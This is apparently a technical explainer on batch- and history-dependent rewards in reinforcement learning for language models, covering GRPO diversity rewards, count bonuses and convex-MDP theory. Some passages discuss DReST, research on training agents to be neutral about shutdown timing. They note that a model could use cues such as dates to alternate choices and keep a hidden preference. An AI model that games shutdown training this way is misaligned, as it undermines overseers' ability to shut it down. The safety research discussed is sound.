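# Rewards that depend on a batch or a training history, and the behaviour they teach AI models

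## What are population-level and history-dependent rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Usually the score for an attempt at a task depends on that attempt alone. An answer to a maths problem, for instance, is right or wrong whatever the program wrote on other occasions. A population-level reward also depends on other attempts in the same batch, for example on how many of them gave the same answer. A history-dependent reward depends on attempts from earlier in training, for example on how often the program has already reached the same place in a game.

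Researchers mostly use such rewards to get variety. Some want a program to explore widely before it settles on a strategy, and others want the finished program to produce varied output. A smaller line of safety research uses one such reward to try to make artificial agents neutral about when people shut them down.

### Episodes, policies and advantages

An episode is one complete run of a task, such as one game or one answer to a prompt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a sequence of states, actions and rewards that ends at some time T. The policy is the rule, set by the model's parameters, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or word fragment, though many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action. The reward is the number that the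 training process assigns to what happened. It may come from an automatic check of the answer or from a second model trained to imitate human ratings.

Policies are generally probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Policy-gradient training adjusts those probabilities directly. The model produces some answers, the training process scores them, and a small change to the parameters makes each answer more or less likely in future. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the update to a product of two factors: the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled action more likely, and a number for how good the action was. A positive number makes the action more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

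The raw reward is a poor choice for this number. If every answer earns between 8 and 10, each sampled answer gets a large push upwards, and noise hides the small differences that matter. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is roughly the reward to expect in that situation. The result is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action being evaluated.

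Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward. For language models the critic is typically about as large as the model itself, which is expensive. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question from the current policy (64 in their experiments), scores each one, and computes

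advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every word of an answer then receives that answer's advantage. The set of answers is called a rollout group. Some later variants leave out the division because it gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

GRPO compares answers with one another, but its reward is population-level only if the reward for one answer depends on the others. With an ordinary reward, a correct answer earns 1 whatever the other answers are, and the group affects only the baseline used to calculate the advantage. GRPO is convenient for population-level rewards because it already groups the answers during training.

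### One batch and three rewards

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B. The policy answers it eight times, giving A six times and B twice.

The first example is a reward that depends only on the answer and gives 1 to anything correct. All eight answers get 1, so the group mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that whenever all the samples in a group solve the problem, GRPO has no gradient except from a separate term that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. This reward therefore neither pushes the six-to-two split towards four and four nor stops it from drifting to eight and none.

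A reward that depends on the batch can tell A from B. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, pay each valid answer 1 − (f − 1/L), where f is the answer's share of the valid answers in the group and L is the number of valid options. Invalid answers get −1. Here L is 2, so the target share is one half, and the payments are:

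- each A: 1 − (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.75
- each B: 1 − (0.25 − 0.5) = 1.25

The group mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each A gets an advantage of about −0.58 and each B about +1.73. The update makes B more likely. GRPO would assign the same advantages if B were right and A were wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. When a group contains only two levels of reward, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size, so a mild preference for the rarer answer changes the policy as much as a correctness reward would. Without the division, the advantages are −0.125 and +0.375.

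The batch reward also depends on chance. A policy that already chose A and B with equal probability would produce a split of six to two or seven to one in about 28% of batches of eight, and each time the update would favour the scarcer answer. These errors are equally likely to favour A or B and tend to cancel over many batches, but any single update is a noisy guide to how the policy should change.

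For a reward that depends on earlier training, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, supply a simple formula. They add a bonus of min{1, √(1/N)}, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question during training. If A has come up 100 times and B only 4 times, each A gets a bonus of 0.1 and each B gets 0.5, and the bonus favours B just as the batch reward did. But the counts could be the other way round. Perhaps the model gave B almost exclusively for the first part of training and has only lately moved to A. Then each A gets 0.5 and each B gets 0.1, and the bonus favours the answer that already fills three quarters of the batch. (In two refined versions of the method Song and colleagues switch the bonus off when every answer in the batch is correct, as here; the figures are for the plain version.)

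Song and colleagues call the two aims historical exploration and batch exploration. For batch exploration, they use a penalty instead of a bonus. Each answer in a batch of n loses 1/n for every other answer in the batch that matches it. In the example, each A would lose 5/8 and each B would lose 1/8.

When GRPO uses a batch-dependent reward, its baseline is no longer independent of the action being evaluated, as it should be, because changing one answer changes the rewards of the others and so changes their mean. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the baseline then changes the training objective and does not merely add noise. Diversity methods in current use may therefore not fully do what their designers intended.

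### Two meanings of "population"

The literature uses "population" in two senses. In the example above, the population is a set of samples, eight answers drawn from one policy. In evolutionary computing, and in the branch of reinforcement learning that borrows from it, the population is a set of different policies or solutions, each with its own parameters. *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compares its own encouragement of varied correct answers from one model to the older practice of encouraging variety among good policies.

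Six A answers and two B answers could come from one policy that chooses A with probability 0.75 on every draw, or from eight policies, six of which always answer A and two of which always answer B. A reward computed from the eight answers is the same in both cases. But a single policy taken from the set of eight has no variety, because it either always answers A or always answers B.

### Four families of method

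Count-based bonuses are the oldest of the methods considered here. The agent trains on the reward r = e + β·i, where e is the task's own reward, i is a bonus for novelty, and β scales the bonus (*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2019). A common choice for i is one divided by the square root of the number of visits to the current state. The exact same screen may hardly ever recur in a video game, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) replaced the count with a pseudo-count, an estimate derived from a model of how probable each state is.

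Global bonuses use all of the agent's experience, and *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) observes that they eventually run out. Episodic bonuses restart the count in each episode. An episodic bonus that uses nothing from outside the episode is strictly an ordinary reward, since the agent's score for one run does not depend on any other run.

Batch diversity rewards compare the answers in a rollout group, as in the worked example. They can compare features of the answers, since exact matching would be useless for long texts. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a reward that counts how many stories in the group share a given story's genre, style or tone.

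Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that are, in the words of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), "individually high-performing and collectively diverse". The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015). It divides the space of possible features into a grid, called the archive, and keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. At each step it copies a stored solution with small changes and tests the copy, which enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there. In *DEI* (2026), for example, the solutions are small programs that fight one another inside a simulated computer memory, and one of the two grid axes is the share of that memory a program touches. The variety lies in the collection, so no single policy has to be varied. The population is a set of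 solutions, and for archive-based algorithms such as MAP-Elites, *Quality Diversity for Multi-task Optimization* (2020) identifies it with the archive itself.

Frequency penalties reduce the reward for a behaviour the more often it has already occurred. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses one with a direct safety purpose, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing the same time of shutdown.

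| Family | What the method counts | Over what span | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonuses | Visits to a state, or earlier uses of an answer | All training so far (global) or the current episode (episodic) | One policy |
| Batch diversity rewards | Answers that match or resemble this one | One rollout group | One policy |
| Quality-diversity search | Stored solutions with similar features, and how good they are | The whole search | An archive of separate solutions |
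| Frequency penalties (DReST) | Earlier choices of the same time of shutdown | A fixed series of episodes | One policy, which cannot observe its earlier choices |

For DReST, Thornley and colleagues call a single run a mini-episode and the series over which they count choices a meta-episode. In standard usage, the reward for an episode does not depend on earlier episodes, so they consider the whole series the closer match to the standard term. Any reward in the table can be made an ordinary one in the same way, by extending the "episode" to include everything the reward depends on. This is mathematically sound, but it hides what makes these rewards unusual, which is that training scores the extended episode while the policy acts within a single run and generally sees nothing outside it. We therefore use "episode" here to mean a single run.

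### Per-episode disposition

A model's per-episode disposition is the set of probabilities of its possible behaviours in one episode, given only what it can observe there. One way to estimate it is to give the model the same prompt many times in separate sessions and count the results. In 2025, Anschel and colleagues asked models to select one country from a list, 100 times per model. ChatGPT-4o chose Japan 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose it 87% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 chose Germany 82% of the time. This is mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few of many acceptable ones. The probabilities also depend on what the model observes. Claude's most common choice changed when the researchers replaced "select" with "sample" in the request, and Gemini's rate of choosing Germany fell to 48% when they shuffled the list on each draw.

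A deployed model typically answers one prompt in one session, with no rollout group and no running count of what it said during training. A population-level or history-dependent reward can therefore affect what a user sees only through the disposition it taught the model, which is expressed in the model's probabilities for that one episode.

High reward during training does not guarantee this. Song and colleagues give two deliberately extreme cases. A model can collect the history bonus by filling each batch with copies of whichever answer currently has the lowest count. Its answers then vary over the course of training but hardly at all at any given moment, and the finished model would repeat whatever answer it was giving when training stopped. Conversely, a model can satisfy the batch penalty by producing the same few distinct answers to an unsolved question every time, without ever adding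 a new one. Their experiments on maths problems showed a milder difference. On unsolved questions, batches of eight contained on average 5.39 different answers under the batch penalty, against 4.86 under a version of the history bonus and 4.81 under plain GRPO, so the history bonus had barely changed how varied the model was at a given point in training.

The shutdown proposal aims to instil the disposition itself. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that alternated between early and late shutdown would have a balanced record over the series, but its choice in each run would not be random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to neural networks, including language models, therefore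 prevents the agent from observing or remembering which shutdown times it chose before. Without that record, the agent cannot alternate on purpose, so it can vary its choices across the series only by randomising within each run.

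## Why does a fixed reward fail to teach a model to vary its behaviour?

In the earlier example, a reward of 1 for any correct answer left the split between A and B to chance. Changing the amounts does not help, because if one answer gets a slightly higher reward, training moves towards giving that answer every time. The same problem arises in tasks with many steps. The proof describes a policy by how often it does each thing.

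### Ordinary reward is a weighted sum

A policy's occupancy measure, d, is the long-run share of time the policy spends in each combination of state and action. For a policy that faces one question and answers A three times out of four and B otherwise, d(A) = 0.75 and d(B) = 0.25. In a longer task, d also depends on where earlier actions lead. For example, if a policy never enters a corridor, d is zero for everything inside it. Many papers use a discounted version, which gives later steps less weight and rescales the shares so they still add to 1.

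The average reward of a policy is then

J = Σ r(s,a) · d(s,a),

where r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s and the sum runs over all such pairs. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove this by changing the order of addition. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, they work out how often each pair occurs and multiply by what it pays. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of such a task.)

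The score J is linear in d, the share of the time the policy gives each answer, so moving 1% of the time from B to A changes the score by the same amount whatever the current split. If the reward is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, the score is 0.8 + 0.2·d(A), which is highest when the policy answers A every time.

With many states, some values of d are impossible, because a policy cannot spend time in a state without first reaching it. The possible values form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A linear function on such a solid reaches its highest value at a corner, so at least one deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed reward. When A and B give the same reward, as in the earlier example, every mixture of the two is also optimal.

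### Goals that no fixed reward can match

A common way to encourage variety is to maximise entropy, −Σ d·log d, where d is the probability of each answer. With two answers, entropy is 0 when the policy always gives the same one, 0.56 at a split of 75 to 25 and 0.69 at an even split. Moving a quarter of the policy's answers from A to B therefore raises entropy if the policy starts at 75% A and lowers it if the policy starts at 50%. A fixed reward for B can't encourage the move in the first case and discourage it in the second.

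Entropy is a concave function of d, which means that the average of two occupancy measures has at least the average of their entropies. Maximising a concave function is the same as minimising its negative, which is convex, so this subject has two names, "convex MDPs" and "concave-utility reinforcement learning". It also includes goals other than variety. In imitation learning, for example, the goal can be to minimise the squared distance between the policy's d and an expert's.

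A stationary reward depends only on the state and action and does not change over time. Zahavy and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that for some tasks and some convex goals, no stationary reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the goal. Every stationary reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, but for some goals, such as maximising entropy, no deterministic policy is optimal, so the two sets of optimal policies cannot be equal.

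Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove the second step with the smallest possible case, which has one state, two actions and a single decision. Their entropy goal (with a small constant added to keep it smooth) is strictly concave, and it has the same value whether the probability of choosing one action is p or 1 − p. Its value at one half, midway between p and 1 − p, must therefore be higher than at either, so one half is the only optimum.

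Hard limits have a similar effect. Suppose answer A earns more reward than answer B, but the policy may give A at most 60% of the time. The best permitted policy gives A exactly 60% of the time, which no deterministic policy can do.

The lemma covers only some goals because a concave goal can still peak at a corner, for instance when the pressure for variety is too weak to outweigh a difference in quality. In such cases, a fixed reward is good enough.

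### A reward that follows the policy

Zahavy and colleagues keep the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and change the reward as training proceeds. They use the fact that a smooth convex function equals, at each point, the highest of its tangent planes. Minimising a convex goal f can therefore be restated as a game:

minimise over d, and maximise over λ, the quantity λ·d − f*(λ).

Here λ is the slope of a tangent plane, with one entry for each state and action, and f*(λ), the Fenchel conjugate, corrects for the plane's height. For any fixed λ, the expression is linear in d, so finding the best d is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ.

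The game has two "players", which are two parts of one algorithm. The cost player chooses λ and the policy player chooses the policy. The authors allow several rules for each, and the simplest pair works as follows:

1. Average the occupancy measures of all the policies so far.
2. Set λ to the gradient of f at that average, and use −λ as the reward for this round. The gradient is how much f changes for a small increase in each entry of d.
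3. Train a policy that maximises this reward.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and return to step 1.

With entropy as the goal, the reward in step 2 is −log d − 1, so the highest reward goes to whatever earlier policies did least often. This makes it a history-dependent reward. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues had already used this combination of rules in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) to make agents cover as many states as possible. The combination amounts to an optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956.

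To see the method at work, let answer A be worth 1.0 and answer B 0.8, and let each answer lose an amount equal to its share of a large batch. A batch in which 70% of the answers are A pays 0.3 for each A and 0.5 for each B. The average payment per answer is

F = 1.0·d(A) + 0.8·d(B) − d(A)² − d(B)².

F is concave, and its gradient gives a reward of 1.0 − 2d(A) for A and 0.8 − 2d(B) for B, where d(A) and d(B) are the average shares of each answer across the policies so far. Suppose the first policy always answers A. The reward in the second round is then −1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so the second policy always answers B. The average is now an even split, which makes the reward 0 for A and −0.2 for B, so the third policy always answers A. Each later policy answers A when the average share of A is below 55% and B when it is above. After twenty rounds, eleven policies always answer A and nine always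 answer B, so the average share of A is exactly 55%, the value that maximises F.

At that point both answers receive a reward of −0.1. Freezing the reward there and training one final policy on it would again leave the result to chance, because every split between the two answers would have the same average reward. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) discuss this mistake for tasks with constraints in *ReLOAD*, and call it "the scalarization fallacy". Finding the right weight for the constraint relative to the task does not in general produce the right policy. In this kind of problem, the reward has to keep changing in response to what the policy does.

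### The average converges, but the last policy may not

None of the twenty policies in the example varies its answer. Only the collection does, and the formal guarantee is about the collection too.

The guarantee depends on each player's average regret, which is how much worse it did per round than the best single choice in hindsight. Zahavy and colleagues show that the average occupancy measure is within the sum of the two average regrets of the optimum. For the rules they consider, both regrets shrink at least as fast as 1/√K over K rounds, so halving the error takes up to four times as many rounds. The theorem does not cover the policy from round K. With the simplest rules, that policy is the best response to one fixed reward, and it can always be deterministic.

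Moskovitz and colleagues call the two properties average-iterate and last-iterate convergence. They illustrate the difference with a game where one player picks x to make the product xy small and the other picks y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients, the pair (x, y) spirals outwards for any positive step size, while the average of all the pairs still approaches zero. In a simulated walking task with a height limit, the researchers saw individual training runs swing between walking normally and lying on the ground.

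They replace each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This correction anticipates where the other player is heading and bends the spiral inwards. They prove that the last pair then converges in games of this type if both players use the correction. If only one does, the players can still cycle, so a developer cannot fix the problem by adjusting the reward rule without also changing the reinforcement learning algorithm.

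A developer could instead deploy the average of the policies. One way is to store every policy, draw one at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end, which Hazan and colleagues call a mixture. In the example, this gives A with probability 0.55 in every episode, so the deployed system varies its behaviour even though no single policy does. However, a language model trained for a thousand rounds would require storing a thousand copies.

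The other way is to build a single policy with the same occupancy measure, by setting the probability of each action in a state to d(s,a) divided by the total time spent in that state. A standard result guarantees that this policy matches the mixture's long-run shares, but individual episodes can still differ. If the same choice comes up ten times in an episode, the mixture of always-A and always-B policies gives ten As or ten Bs, while the single policy usually gives some of each.

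This construction is easy when the states fit in a table but much harder for a neural network. Averaging the networks' parameters does not work, as Moskovitz and colleagues note, and even averaging the action probabilities can fail. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a task of six states: a start, two middle states and three end states, with a choice of left or right at each of the first two steps. For example, one policy in such a task might go left at the start two thirds of the time, then go left or right with equal probability from the left middle state and always go right from the right middle state. It reaches each end state a third of the time, and so does its mirror image. But a policy that averages their action probabilities reaches the end states 37.5%, 25% and 37.5% of the time, which is less even than either. This happens because the share of time spent in a later state depends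 on products of earlier probabilities, and averaging the probabilities before multiplying them generally gives a different result from averaging the products. This is also why entropy is concave in d but not in the policy.

Some diversity goals are not concave even in d. *Diversity Is All You Need*, a method for training a set of distinct skills, rewards each skill for visiting states that identify it. Zahavy and colleagues show that this amounts to maximising a convex function. Their algorithm still runs when the problem is not convex, but it gives only upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value.

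### Why the same penalty can give 60% or 55%

In the example, the batch reward subtracts each answer's share once, but the reward that led to 55% subtracted it twice, so the result is different.

Suppose training credits each answer only with its own reward, as a standard policy-gradient method does. If a share p of the answers are A, each A gets a reward of 1.0 − p and each B gets 0.8 − (1 − p) = p − 0.2. Updates raise p while A's reward is higher and lower it while B's is higher. They stop at p = 0.6, where both rewards are 0.4.

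| Share of A | Payment for each A | Payment for each B | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.405 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| 100% | 0.00 | (0.80) | 0.000 |

The average reward is highest when 55% of the batch is A, but training on individual rewards does not stay there, because an A still gets 0.10 more than a B. This happens because an extra A also lowers the reward of every other A in the batch, and its own reward does not include that loss. Economists would call the loss an externality, like the delay that one more car imposes on other traffic. Including it changes the value of an extra A from 1.0 − p to 1.0 − 2p, and the value of an extra B from 0.8 − (1 − p) to 0.8 − 2(1 − p). The two new values are equal at 55%. These figures assume a large batch. In a batch of eight, training settles at about 61% A, and the average reward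 is highest at about 56%.

The theory of mean-field games describes the 60% outcome. A mean-field game has so many players that no single one affects the overall distribution, so each treats that distribution as fixed and does the best it can. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Geist, Perolat and colleagues, 2022) connected such games to the problems in this section. Its result, as explained in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024), is that the policies that maximise a concave goal are exactly the equilibria of a mean-field game in which each player's reward is the goal's gradient.

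The result also works in reverse. The single-charge payments, 1.0 − d(A) and 0.8 − d(B), are the gradient of

1.0·d(A) + 0.8·d(B) − ½d(A)² − ½d(B)²,

and 60% is where this function peaks. Training on individual payments therefore does maximise a well-defined goal, but one with half the penalty that the designer wrote down. A designer who wants the best average payment can charge each answer twice its share.

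The strength of the penalty matters more than this factor of two. If each answer loses c times its share, A's share settles at 0.5 + 0.1/c under individual crediting and at 0.5 + 0.05/c when training maximises the total, with both capped at 1. Individual crediting therefore produces only A when c is 0.2 or less. A very large c brings both results close to an even split, but the model then gives the worse answer nearly half the time.

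### Training one policy on a moving reward

Later work has mostly tried to avoid using a collection of policies. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) proves that the usual policy-gradient formula still holds for any differentiable goal, if the reward for each state and action is the gradient of the goal at the current policy's occupancy measure, d. In practice, one runs the current policy a few times, estimates d from those runs, computes the reward from d, and uses the same runs for an ordinary update. This is a population-level reward because it depends on the current policy's other runs.

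In the two-answer example, a policy that answers A 75% of the time would receive −0.5 for each A and 0.3 for each B, so the update would make B more likely. With accurate estimates and small steps, the probability of A settles at 0.55, where the two rewards are equal. This gives a single policy that randomises in each episode. The simplest two-player method never produced one because it jumped each round to whichever answer had the higher reward, whereas here the policy changes a little at a time and the reward depends on the current policy. Larger steps or out-of-date estimates can bring back the swings between answers.

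Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO and similar algorithms carry over in the same way. These algorithms already make small updates based on a local approximation, so they need only the gradient at the current policy, whatever the goal's overall shape. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and then picks the best, does not carry over directly, because the equation behind it no longer describes the optimal policy. Milosevic and Scherf also point out that a neural network's parameters relate to its occupancy measure so irregularly that these methods can only look for a local optimum. This is equally true with ordinary rewards, but it means that convergence proofs for tables of states do not automatically apply to large models.

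The strongest guarantees need more assumptions. Lin and colleagues study tasks too large for a table, and assume that known features of the states and actions describe how the task moves from one state to the next. One version of their algorithm collects new data for every update and needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε⁴ to get within ε of the optimum. Another reuses old data and needs about 1/ε² runs, but its guarantee includes an additional error that depends on the type of policy. Both guarantees apply to a mixture that picks one of the training policies at random. For the last policy alone, Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Wolf, Fatkhullin and He on maximising entropy under constraints, which needs about 1/ε⁶ runs and makes its own assumptions about the policy and the task. The problems differ, so the rates are not directly comparable.

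All these guarantees concern expected shares over many runs, and a goal that scores the mix of behaviour within one short run can favour different policies. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (Mutný, Janik and Krause, 2022) shows that, for expected shares, no sequence of different policies does better on average than a single optimal one. Its algorithm still changes policy from run to run, because repeating one random policy duplicates some visits by chance, and choosing each policy in light of the earlier runs brings the actual record to the target sooner. This helps when the aim is to collect varied data, as in the paper's example of a drone surveying wildlife, but not when the aim is a model that varies its behaviour within each episode.

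## Does the model learn to randomise, to take turns or to follow cues?

Randomising is only one way to produce a varied batch. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B, and each response in a batch of eight gets a reward of 1 minus the fraction of the batch that gave the same answer. The average reward is highest, at 0.5, when the batch splits evenly. If the prompts are identical and the model cannot see its other responses, it has to randomise to get near that split. If it can see them, it can take turns, answering A and B alternately. If the prompts differ in some irrelevant detail, the model can also let that detail decide, for instance by choosing whichever answer the prompt lists first.

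| Disposition | Average payment, eight answers to one prompt | Average payment, eight prompts, four with each cue |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0 | 0 |
| Randomises with equal probability | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| Takes turns (needs to see earlier answers) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follows the cue | 0 | 0.5 |

Randomising earns less than 0.5 because it gives exactly four of each answer in only 27% of batches. The average shortfall in a batch of n answers is 1/(2n), which is 0.0625 for eight answers and less than 0.01 for 64. The reward therefore favours taking turns wherever the model can do so, but only slightly in large batches. The last column assumes that exactly four prompts carry each cue. If chance decides which prompts carry which cue, following the cue earns 0.4375, the same as randomising.

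These dispositions differ in how predictable the model is in a single episode. An observer can predict a model that takes turns from its last answer, and a model that follows cues from the prompt. Under Thornley and colleagues' definition, a model that follows cues has a preference in each situation, because it would make the same choice there every time.

### Why memory makes randomness unnecessary

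Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, studied how memory affects exploration within one episode. In their main example, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to explore both. When it returns to the middle, an agent that acts only on its current position cannot tell which room it has already explored. If it flips a fair coin each time, it explores the same room twice in half of all episodes. An agent with memory can explore one room and then the other in every episode, without randomising.

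Over many episodes, both agents divide their time equally between the rooms, so the entropy of their average visits is the same. The previous section discussed this kind of goal. Mutti and colleagues instead measure the entropy of each episode's visits and then take the average. Because entropy is concave, this average can never exceed the entropy of the average visits, and uneven episodes lower it.

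A deterministic policy with memory can always achieve the best possible value. In the proof, the state is the whole record of the episode so far, and the reward, given at the last step, is the entropy of the finished record. This reward function is fixed, so at least one optimal policy for the enlarged task is deterministic.

A memoryless policy generally does worse than one with memory. Where the best move depends on how the agent reached its position, the memoryless policy has to randomise, so it sometimes picks the wrong move. It must randomise more in positions where the move chosen by the policy with memory varies more with the agent's history.

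An agent can sometimes use a step counter instead of memory. In the two-room example, it could go left at the first step and right halfway through the episode. Hiding a model's earlier choices is therefore not enough to prevent it from taking turns if it can still see a session number or a date, since it could give one answer on odd days and the other on even days.

Finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The number of possible sequences of states grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and three states over nine steps can produce 19,683. But the result is about finding the exact optimum in arbitrary tasks, and particular tasks can be easy. In one three-state test, Mutti and colleagues needed a memory of only the current state and the one before. Alternating between two answers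 requires remembering only the last answer, so a developer cannot rely on NP-hardness to keep a model from taking turns.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, compared a policy with memory to a memoryless one over 1,000 runs of a task with three states and six steps. The policy with memory divided its time equally between the states in every run, which gives the maximum entropy of log 3, or about 1.10. The memoryless policy, optimised for the long-run average, randomised in all three states and produced some uneven runs. A run with three, two and one visits, for example, would have an entropy of 1.01. They also prove that the possible loss from optimising for the long-run average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when n runs are scored together, so it is largest when only one run is scored.

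*Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) considers different ways of collecting a batch of several episodes. If an agent runs the episodes one after another and remembers them, the batch is mathematically one long episode, so a deterministic policy with memory is optimal, as it is for a single episode. The same is true if the episodes run in parallel under a central controller that sees them all. If parallel episodes cannot communicate, the best policy is in general random. The proof uses a task with seven states, where the best policy chooses at random between up and down at two junctions because a deterministic policy would take the same turn in every run.

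A rollout group most resembles parallel episodes without communication, because the model writes each answer without seeing the others. DReST creates a similar condition across a series of runs by hiding the agent's earlier choices from it.

### What changes when the agent sees its record

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) gave agents their own visit counts as an extra input, a method they call SOFE (Stationary Objectives For Exploration). An agent that sees only its surroundings gets different count-based bonuses for the same move at different times. Adding the counts to its input makes the bonus a fixed function of what it observes, without changing the bonus formula.

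In mazes of 32 by 32 squares, the extra input was a map of counts, which a second small network processed alongside the picture of the maze. Exact counts are impractical for tasks with image input, so for those tasks the researchers supplied all or part of a matrix that summarises what the agent has seen.

In most of the results, agents did better when they could see the record. In a maze where reaching the goal takes 75 coordinated moves, three of the algorithms tested came close to the best possible score only when the agent could see its counts. One of the three used a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step and could in principle have kept the counts itself. An agent that is able to remember is therefore not guaranteed to learn to use that ability well. Agents that could see their counts also covered more of a large 3D game map, and more of 100 simulated apartments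 that they had not trained in.

Results were mixed on DeepSea, a grid where the agent must move right at every step to reach the reward. The researchers compared SOFE with DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. On the largest grid, with both using the DQN algorithm, SOFE averaged 0.42 and DeRL averaged 0.10. But across three algorithms and five grid sizes, SOFE had the higher average in only 7 of 15 comparisons.

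In a further test, the researchers gave trained agents false counts that marked every square but one as already visited, and the agents headed for the remaining one. They had learned to go where the recorded count is zero. Such an agent's behaviour in an episode depends on the counts it receives, true or false, so anyone who deploys it has to decide what counts to supply.

Language models can also answer very differently when their earlier answers are in the conversation. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked eight models the same questions 30 times in separate chats and 30 times in a row in one conversation. Asked for a random digit, GPT-4o gave 7 about 70% of the time in separate chats, but gave each digit about 10% of the time within a conversation. Across all requests for a random choice, the average share of its favourite answer fell from 0.77 in separate chats to 0.29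 in one conversation. On questions about its preferences, the share fell less, from 0.89 to 0.68.

Vo and colleagues did not train the models on any reward for variety. They kept the wording the same on every turn and shuffled the options in both settings, so the change probably came from the models seeing their earlier answers. Evenly spread answers within one conversation are therefore poor evidence of how varied a model's answers will be across fresh sessions.

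### Why it matters whether the batch has one prompt or many

Evolutionary game theory has a similar distinction. Suppose cheating benefits the cheater when it is rare but not when it is common, so that a population settles at a stable share of cheating, p. *When honesty and cheating pay off* describes two ways to produce this mixture in a game where weak animals can falsely signal strength. Either a fixed share p of the weak animals always cheat, or each weak animal cheats with probability p.

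*Negative frequency‐dependent interactions can underlie phenotypic heterogeneity in a clonal microbial population* describes genetically identical foragers that must each specialise in one of two foods without knowing what the others will choose. If all of them choose food A, one that chooses B does better, and the reverse is also true. The stable outcome is a split at which both foods are equally beneficial. Since the foragers are identical, a single genetic rule has to produce both behaviours. Answers in a rollout group are in a similar position, because they come from the same parameters and the model writes each one without seeing the rest.

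A single policy that faces many prompts can instead resemble a population of fixed types, with each prompt as a type. Suppose a policy answers A with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. In a large batch with one answer per prompt, about half the answers are A. A and B then earn the same reward, so training creates no pressure to change either probability.

When all the rollouts in a group come from the same prompt, the rarer answer earns more reward until the two answers are equally likely. Relying on a cue in the prompt cannot help the model, because every rollout in the group responds to the same text.

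This requires the inputs to be identical. If each copy of the model receives a different timestamp, search result or starting position, it can use that difference as a cue. If the copies differ only in the reasoning they write before answering, and that reasoning determines the answer, the model is still randomising, because the prompt does not determine the reasoning.

In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how mixing inputs affects a related penalty. They trained language models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word fragment to a few of them. A balancing penalty discourages the router from overusing any expert. To calculate it, they multiply each expert's share of the fragments by the average probability that the router assigns to that expert, then add up the products.

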